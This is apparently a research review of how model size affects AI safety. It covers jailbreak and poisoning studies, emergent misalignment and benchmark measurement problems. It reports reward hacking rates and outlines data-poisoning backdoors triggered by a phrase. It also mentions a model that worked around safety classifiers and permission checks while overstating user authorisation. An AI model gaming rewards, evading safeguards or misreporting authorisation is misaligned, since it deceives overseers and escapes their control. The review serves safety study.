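A year earlier, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared favourably with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on many measures of alignment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Haiku 4.5 was the newest of the three, so improvements in training could have outweighed any benefit of size. The falling scores in the 5.5 generation are a real pattern, but they come from one set of releases and are weak evidence that making a model larger makes it better aligned.

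An outside test found much larger differences between developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did this 4.1% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These developers don't disclose their models' sizes, but the equal rates for the two Claude models suggest that size matters less here than how a company trains its models.

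Controlled experiments support this explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while more text about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Kaplan warns that flawed reinforcement learning tasks, used later in training, can also directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

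Misconduct may have more serious consequences in larger models even if it becomes rarer. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's judgement that this was its best-aligned model to date but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by 50%. A model that can only answer questions has no opportunity to bypass controls on its actions, but in internal use Anthropic caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised.

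### Systematic and erratic failures

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One may make the same mistake every time, while the other makes a different one on each attempt. Repeated tests are likely to reveal a systematic failure, which could come from a mistaken belief or an unintended goal. Erratic failures are harder to anticipate but less likely to work consistently towards a harmful end.

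*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its average is correct and all its error is variance. If the two answers are 80 and 100 instead, the average is 90 and bias² and variance are both 100, so variance makes up half the error and incoherence is 0.5.

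Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models reasoned or acted for longer, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of size varied. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more coherently than smaller ones on easy questions, but at least as incoherently on hard ones. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

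A model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, total error drops from 100 to 20, while incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 20% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the measure could miss some deliberate misconduct. A model that pursued a hidden goal only when it saw a good opportunity would behave differently from run to run, so much of its misconduct would count as variance.

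### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful material can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o mini showed almost no such effect after the same training, so it seemed that the problem might require a large model.

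*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that training on narrowly harmful data can make even small models broadly misaligned. The training data contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, rather than the insecure code used in earlier work. Broad misalignment appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters. In the strongest cases, up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, so the training hadn't simply broken the model.

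The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the training material than with a minimum model size for the effect. A small model may learn little from subtle flaws in code but still learn the pattern from plainly harmful advice. Researchers can therefore study the effect in models that fit on an ordinary computer. Anyone with access to a small model's weights can cause the effect cheaply, either deliberately or by training on bad data they haven't checked.

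## Does safety training hold equally well at every size and for every kind of input?

To give a harmful answer, a model has to comply with a harmful request and also be competent enough to do what the request asks:

share of harmful answers = share of requests it complies with × share of those it answers competently

Suppose a small model complies with 80% of harmful requests but only 10% of its answers are competent, while a large model complies with 10% and 90% of its answers are competent. The small model then gives competent, harmful answers to 8% of the requests and the large one to 9%.

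The two models have nearly equal totals but need different remedies. The small model does little harm because it has little competence, so it needs better refusals, ideally before its developer makes it more capable. If its competence rose to 50% while its refusals stayed the same, it would give harmful answers to 40% of requests. The large model is already competent, so its developer needs to protect its existing refusals. Without any refusals, its total would rise to 90%, while the small model's would reach only 10%. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which also multiplies accuracy by compliance, reports that when safeguards are removed from Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the larger models have greater dangerous capabilities.

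Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that get a response judged harmful. This rate depends on both whether the model complies and how competent its answer is. A judge may count a vague, repetitive answer as harmful even though it would help nobody, or count nonsense as safe even though the model never refused.

### What size and adversarial training contribute

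In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) largely kept differences in competence from affecting the comparison by testing classifiers, which sort text into categories. They used models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and trained them on tasks such as telling spam from ordinary email. Even the smallest model classified at least 98% of the emails correctly before any attack. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't affect the attack success rate.

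Size alone didn't reliably make the models harder to attack. When they sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the one with 12 billion parameters. But when they classified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When they compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

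Larger models did resist attacks better on the one task in which models wrote answers to harmful questions. For this task, Howe and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models that had already been through safety training. Before any attack, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1% of the questions, while the 0.5-billion model refused 55.6%. The researchers think the larger models had learned more from the same kind of safety training.

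Howe and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the attacks they find, support this explanation. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more. They were also more robust to attacks that differed slightly from those in training. When the attack looked very different, training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

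Attackers benefit from extra computation too. For each model, the relationship between the two sides' spending was roughly

A = k × D^s

where D is the compute the defender spends on adversarial training and A is the compute the attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, a defender who doubled the training would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. After ten doublings, the defender would be spending 1,024 times the original amount and the attacker would need only 32 times as much as before.

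Larger models had a higher k when Howe and colleagues measured both sides' compute as a share of pretraining compute. The same proportional effort in training therefore meant that a larger model took more compute to attack, and they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most a few billion parameters. The comparison also treats compute that the defender uses once, in training, as equivalent to compute that the attacker uses again for every input.

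### Refusals in small models

Surveys of released models show more variation, because each developer does its own safety training. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. They used direct requests, which ask plainly for something harmful, and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. The table gives the average attack success rates for some of the models, over five sets of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak:

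| Model | Parameters | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 63.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 47.4% | 31.3% |

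Yi and colleagues conclude that security tends to weaken as models get smaller, but the comparisons within model families don't support this. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 31% of the time against the 13 smaller models and 25% against the three larger ones. Within the Qwen family, however, larger models were better at refusing direct harmful requests but worse at resisting jailbreaks. Among Meta's Llama 3 and 3.2 models, both direct requests and jailbreaks succeeded least often against the smallest model.

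TinyLlama appears safer under jailbreak attacks than when a user asks it directly for something harmful. Yi and colleagues examined the responses and found that the model often failed to understand the more complicated prompts and wrote unrelated text, which the judge counted as harmless even though the model hadn't refused.

A larger survey by Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models on 70 harmful questions. Twenty-two of the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests, and 36 had an average attack success rate above 40%. Size explained very little of the variation. Its rank correlation with the average rate was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means a larger model was always more vulnerable and −1 means it was always safer.

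General ability had a stronger effect, but its direction depended on the kind of request. Models with higher MMLU scores were much less likely to give harmful answers to direct requests (correlation −0.71). They were more likely to give them under two of the more sophisticated attacks (correlations 0.54 and 0.55), probably because they were better at following what the attacker wanted. Models trained on more text also tended to resist direct requests better, but not these two attacks.

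Wang and colleagues also tested two mid-sized models for comparison. The rate on direct requests was 35.7% for Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.0% for its 14-billion one, but the average over all attacks was nearly the same at 4 billion parameters (40.5%) as at 14 billion (40.6%). In the StableLM family, the rate on direct requests was 18.6% for a 12-billion-parameter model and 61.4% and 75.7% for two 1.6-billion versions. Larger models in a family therefore often refuse direct requests better, but a skilled attacker can remove much of that advantage. Some of the difference between sizes may also come from training (see "Why might a test result from one size not hold at another?").

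Harmful answers from the weakest models are often of little use. The most vulnerable families tended to repeat themselves, with repetition rates above 0.4, compared with less than 0.05 for the two mid-sized models. One TinyLlama model answered a request for ways to hurt people by repeating a generic phrase. The judge counted such answers as harmful, so a 60% rate of harmful answers from a model like this mostly measures compliance. The same rate would be much more worrying for a model that gives detailed, accurate answers.

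Rates from different studies are hard to compare. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 0.8% of direct requests in the survey by Yi and colleagues but 14.3% in the one by Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different judges and questions. Wang and colleagues included subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice, which some developers may not have trained their models to refuse.

### How compression and further training affect refusals

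Quantisation did little harm to models' refusals in either survey, which matters because models on phones are usually quantised. Yi and colleagues found no clear loss of robustness when they tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at 8 and 4 bits. Wang and colleagues found slight improvements across the Qwen2.5 series, with the best method cutting the attack success rate by 15.9%. They suggest that lower precision filters out some of the noise that attacks exploit. Alternatively, the quantised models may have been slightly worse at following the attacks, which would lower the success rate without strengthening refusals. Neither survey tested compression as extreme as PrismML's 1.1 bits per parameter.

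Distillation can produce a capable model with few refusals, because the student learns only what the teacher's examples contain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 47.4% of direct requests, compared with 5.9% for Meta's own model of that size. DeepSeek started from a version of Llama without Meta's safety training, so the distillation probably failed to add refusals rather than removed existing ones. Either way, a user who switched from Meta's model to the distilled one for its better reasoning would also get a model that refuses much less reliably.

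Better training examples can prevent much of this. Wang and colleagues tested two distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters whose developers had included examples of reasoning about safety in the training data. On average, attacks succeeded 6.7% and 1.6% of the time against these models, compared with 28.9% against DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

Training a model to be more helpful can also weaken its refusals. In direct preference optimisation, a common method of post-training, developers train the model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. MiniCPM-2B gave harmful answers to 18.6% of direct requests before this stage and 45.7% after it. Wang and colleagues think the preference data rewarded helpful answers but contained too few good refusals. Some models first refused, then complied later in the same answer.

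### Defences that fit on a phone

A model can resist attacks better if it reasons about whether a request is safe before answering, but doing this for every request would make a phone assistant slow. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason this way only when a request looks like an attack.

The training had two stages. In the first, a larger reasoning model worked through thousands of harmful requests using a written safety policy, and the small models learned from its reasoning. In the second, the researchers found the kinds of attack each original model had failed to refuse and trained it to reason about those. They also trained it to answer ordinary questions and refuse plainly harmful requests without reasoning first.

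A 14-billion-parameter teacher worked better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues suspect that R1's reasoning was too complex for such a small student. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did worse, partly because it sometimes complied with the harmful requests itself.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a large set of adversarial requests, and the average length of its answers to ordinary common-sense questions:

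| Training | Attack success rate | Tokens per ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 42.8% | 29 |
| Refusals without reasoning | 23.3% | 30 |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7% | 317 |
| Selective reasoning | 6.9% | 31 |

The selective model used reasoning on 80% of these adversarial requests and on none of the ordinary questions. It scored 64.3% on school mathematics problems, about the same as the 63.8% before. Without the second stage, the attack success rate was 6.5% but ordinary answers averaged 272 tokens, so that stage mainly makes the model faster.

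The true rate may be higher than 6.9%, because the second stage used requests from the same collection as the test, and the classifier that filtered the training examples also judged the results. On a separate set of questions with three other kinds of attack, the three models' rates were 12–44% before training and 0–6% after, but the same classifier judged these answers too. Shi and colleagues didn't measure whether the models had become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

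Other defences work unevenly on small models. Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to three of the most vulnerable models and cut their average attack success rate from 58% to 10%. The rate fell to almost zero for attacks similar to those in training but barely changed for an attack spread over several conversation turns. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt mainly helped models that were already fairly good at refusing harmful requests. A separate safety classifier can block many attacks (see "Can a small model supervise a large one?"), but it needs memory that a phone may not have.

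Another defence splits words into unusual pieces before the model processes them. It reduced the attack success rate to about 20% for most attacks, partly by making the requests harder to understand. One model took "identity theft" to mean "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. The attack failed because the model misunderstood the request rather than refused it, and the model could misread ordinary requests in the same way.

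### Poisoned training data

Safety can also fail if someone tampers with the training data. An attacker might add documents that give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't contain the phrase.

Earlier studies assumed an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more text, so under this assumption they would be much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models with 0.6, 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

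The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The model still refused without the trigger, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

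Greater size therefore gave no protection in these experiments. Larger models could even be easier to attack, because their larger training sets offer more places to insert the same few hundred documents. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents needed might differ for models a hundred times larger, or for the small models on phones, which often train on far more text per parameter than any model in the study. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, so some backdoors may fade before a model's release.

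### Images and speech

A model that refuses a typed request may comply when part of the same request arrives as an image. Text-based safety training teaches a language model to refuse when its internal state matches certain patterns, but the encoder and connector that process an image can produce states that this training never covered. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier research that found states derived from images falling outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism activates. The model may still understand the image well enough to answer.

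Similarly, large models understand text in many languages in which they have had little safety training, so they may comply with requests in those languages that they would refuse in English. Wang and colleagues found that small models very rarely gave harmful answers in such languages, mainly because they didn't understand the requests.

Speech could cause the same problem in a model with an audio encoder. If the system transcribes speech first, refusals should mostly work as usual, except when transcription errors interfere. The image results don't show how often refusals fail for speech, because the encoders and training data differ.

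Adding vision can also weaken a language model's existing refusals of text requests. *Compositional Unalignment* reports that training a model to follow instructions about images weakens the safety it inherited from the language model, and that a set of safety examples that takes fairly few resources to produce can restore it. The cause may be the same as in distillation and preference training, where the new examples favor useful answers and include few refusals. A developer who adds vision to a language model therefore needs to repeat the text safety tests and run new ones with images.

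Text-only tests can miss much of the damage that later training does to a model's safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained the vision-language model Gemma 3 4B on a narrow set of harmful data, similar to the experiments on emergent misalignment. After this training, its misalignment score was 41.2 in text-only tests and 70.7 in tests with images. Alignment deteriorated substantially even when only 10% of the training data was harmful. These scores measure the effect of deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how safe the model was when Google released it.

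Some text and images are harmful only in combination. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a classmate in a wheelchair and asks for a joke about what this person can't do. Each is harmless alone, but together they are a request to mock someone's disability. The danger can also be accidental. If a user asks "How long should I fry these?" and attaches a photograph of poisonous mushrooms, answering with a cooking time could kill someone. A safety check that examines the text and the image separately will miss both cases.

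Larger models are better at working out what a picture and a sentence mean together, which might help them handle these combinations better but also helps them carry out the combined request. According to *Compositional Unalignment*, frontier models fail on most such pairs in earlier tests, although training aimed at the problem can make models safer. High capability is therefore not enough to make a model safe on these pairs, but this result doesn't show whether smaller models do better or worse.

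A small multimodal model could have a lower attack success rate than a larger one because it doesn't recognise what is in the image, just as TinyLlama often failed to understand complicated prompts. Gulati and Raval tested only one size, so their results can't settle the question either. A fair comparison would test several sizes from one model family, with similar safety training, and check whether each model understood the image before counting a harmless answer as a refusal.

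## Why might a test result from one size not hold at another?

A test score describes one model under one set of conditions. When testers give the same test to a model of a different size, the score can change when the property they care about hasn't, or stay the same when it has. Most of the causes are ordinary measurement problems. A less ordinary one is that large models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do.

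### Scores that stop tracking the skill

A test separates models only over a limited range of ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no relevant ability scores about 25%, and so does one with a little ability that is rarely enough to identify the right option. This floor on scores is part of the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly. Near the top of the scale, a model with 99.5% accuracy makes half as many errors as one with 99% accuracy, but on a 200-question test the expected difference is one question.

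Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons of change. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table compares the attack success rates of two models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters | Plain requests | With jailbreaks | Rise in points | Rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
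|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

Jailbreaks seem to affect the small model far more when measured by the difference between the rates, but slightly less when measured by their ratio. The difference understates the effect on a model whose rate starts near zero, while the ratio understates it for the small model, whose rate could rise at most 8.5-fold before reaching 100%. Odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) can rise without limit. They rose 5.7- to 18.1-fold across the twelve models, so by this measure the jailbreaks had a fairly similar effect at every size.

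Scores near zero are also sensitive to small grading mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 1.8% of harmless replies as harmful, that alone would produce the 72-billion-parameter model's entire rate of harmful replies on plain requests.

Small models can lose points because of how they write their answers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, had models label 400 prompts as coming from a test or from real use. Llama 3.2 3B gave a usable label for 97.5% of the prompts, but the 1B version for only 60%. On those 60%, its accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing. If Manek had counted the unusable replies as wrong, the score would have been 30.5%, far below chance. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the model may have failed to answer the harder prompts. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can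 avoid the problem by comparing those of the two labels instead of reading the text.

A benchmark may even measure different skills at different sizes. Suppose an honesty test consists of long documents, each followed by one honest and one dishonest answer to choose from. If a model understands a share u of the documents, answers honestly on a share s of those and guesses on the rest, then

score = u × s + (1 − u) × 0.5

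If a small model understands 30% of the documents, raising its honesty rate, s, from 60% to 90% raises its score only from 53% to 62%. The same change raises the score of a large model that understands 95% of the documents from about 60% to 88%. The test mostly measures reading in the small model and honesty in the large one. If both are honest 90% of the time, the large model still scores 26 points higher, entirely because it reads better.

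### Unequal elicitation and uneven grading

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a set of transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real-use transcript. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

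An earlier study chose five questions for their performance and cost with GPT-4.1, then used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, AUROC rose by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest of the twelve models. Wording sometimes made a large difference. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the likely motive behind them, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin.

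A test result may not hold at another size if testers tune their prompts, tools or time limits on a large model and reuse them on a small one, or the reverse. Readers can't tell how much this matters unless researchers report what they did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, therefore proposes a standard for reporting model versions and elicitation methods.

Graders also make more mistakes on some models than on others. In Pal's study, a person re-checked about 80 replies from each model. Agreement with the automatic judge was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the twelve models, agreement fell as attack success rose (correlation −0.96), so the attack success rates were least reliable for the models with the highest rates. These figures don't show whether the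 judge counted too many harmful replies or too few.

The choice of grader can determine whether researchers find an effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how 35 open models responded to harmful requests in their original wording and with each of four framings, such as a note that the situation was real. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant when a language model graded the replies, but only 1 was when the researchers graded them by searching for keywords.

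### Safety tests that track capability

If larger models score better on a safety benchmark, the benchmark may simply be rewarding general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this with 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale and found the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. This single capability score captured about 71% of all the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores:

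| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
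| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behaved like capability tests, and their correlations with training compute were just as high. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress in safety.

A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if that gain correlates highly with capability. But a developer can't credit its safety work with an improvement that a larger training run would have produced anyway. Recognising a moral norm is also different from following it, and in this sample the benchmarks of behaviour (MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy) got worse with capability. An overall safety score that averaged ETHICS and sycophancy could stay flat from small models to large ones while the two results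 moved in opposite directions.

The choice of formula can have the same effect as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

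*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that, among 56 benchmarks, those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. One safety concept may cover several separate properties, so this inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made. But a size trend on one safety test may not appear on another with the same label.

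Researchers can try to remove the influence of capability statistically. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, ranks the same models by their safety benchmark results, by an outcome such as avoiding blackmail in fictional scenarios, and by capability. It subtracts the part of the benchmark and outcome rankings that capability predicts, then checks whether the remainders still agree. If they don't, the benchmark may predict the outcome only because capable models do well on both. The audit describes its analyses as exploratory, and because it uses a fixed set of models, its results may not hold for others.

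### Separating size from everything around it

Pal's study also shows how hard it is to attribute a difference between models to size. Six of the twelve models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The other six were much larger, apart from two Google models of undisclosed size. Attacks using jailbreaks succeeded on average 55% of the time against the small models and 18% of the time against the large ones.

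Some replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, and small models produced far more of them (31.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-72B). The judge may have counted some of this confused text as successful attacks. As a stress test, Pal subtracted all of it, which left average attack success rates of about 40% for the small models and 16% for the large ones. The small-model average excludes Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which did unusually well. Including it lowers the average to 36%, which is still above the average for the large models.

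| Model | How it ran | With jailbreaks | After subtracting confused replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Local, 4-bit | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Local, 4-bit | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hosted | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Local, 4-bit | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Local, 4-bit | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hosted | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | Local, 4-bit | 25.4% | 16.2% |
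| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | Hosted | 41.0% | 35.2% |

The small and large models differed in more than size. Pal ran every small model locally in 4-bit form and used every large one through an online service, whose provider may add its own filters. The local Qwen and Llama models chose each token with some randomness, Phi always chose the most probable token, and the hosted models used their providers' settings. The large models were also generally newer or better aligned, although the small Llama models came from a later release than the large ones.

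The corrected figures make these other explanations hard to dismiss. Qwen's rate fell by less than 1 point between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, a 14-fold increase with no change in how the models ran. It fell by 28 points between 7 and 72 billion, a tenfold increase that coincided with the switch to hosting. Llama's rate followed a similar pattern, falling by 4.5 points and then by 21. Before the correction, the drop from the smallest model to the next was 20 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, so the apparent benefit of size among the small models depends heavily on how one counts confused replies.

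Hosting can't explain everything either, since Mixtral was hosted and did nearly as badly as the small models, while Phi ran locally and did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Precision lost through quantisation is probably not the main cause, because earlier research that Pal cites found that 4-bit quantisation usually changes refusals only mildly. Provider filters and differences in safety training remain plausible causes.

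Pal cites HarmBench, a benchmark study that found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another study, an attack that automatically searches for effective text succeeded more often against larger models distilled from DeepSeek's, with its success rate rising from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Pal used fixed prompts, so that study's results may not apply to attacks that adapt to the model.

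The most useful missing control would be to run one model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, both locally at 4 bits and through a hosting service. To isolate the effect of size completely, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same safety training, then run them all at the same precision, without outside filters and with the same rule for choosing tokens. They would also need people to check a sample of every model's replies to correct for the judge's errors. Even then, they would need more than one model of each size, because two models built in exactly the same way can have different weaknesses.

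### Same recipe, same size, different weaknesses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much jailbreak results depend on chance. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text. The researchers made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the safety training examples, and tested each of the 150 versions 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

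For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated how closely the jailbreak prompts that worked on one matched those that worked on the other. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run. It fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for models trained on different data. Which jailbreaks worked on a model therefore depended more on its pretraining run than on the dataset.

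The ranking of attacks also changed. HarmBench includes 91 jailbreak templates, reusable texts that can wrap any request. The most effective template against one model was still the most effective in 67% of cases after the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still succeeded about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data.

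Overall vulnerability also varied by chance. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.4 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. The gaps between Pal's small and large models are much bigger than 3.4 points, so chance in training probably doesn't explain them, but it could easily explain a difference of 3 or 4 points between neighbouring sizes in a family.

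The classifier that judged the replies often missed refusals, so it put average vulnerability at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. The difference between pretraining runs also appeared in 1,200 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, so the classifier didn't create it. The researchers also found this difference in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but they didn't test anything larger than 1 billion. Nobody knows how far such results transfer between runs of larger models, and repeating the experiment is expensive because pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model once takes about 15,000 GPU-hours.

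### What one model's result can predict

A clean test result limits a model's failure rate, but only for that model. Suppose it gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the failure rate were above 1%, the test would have caught at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When a test finds no failures, the usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

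This limit applies to the kinds of request in the test and the way the model ran. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten requests, they may carry little more information than ten trials. The calculation uses no information about other models, so it sets no limit for a larger or smaller model in the same family. Extending the result to another model requires separate evidence that the two models behave alike.

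Some of that evidence exists for capability. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025), the project that trained the base models Chang and colleagues used, tested whether results from small models can predict which pretraining data will work best for larger ones. It covers 25 datasets, ten benchmark tasks and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. At 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

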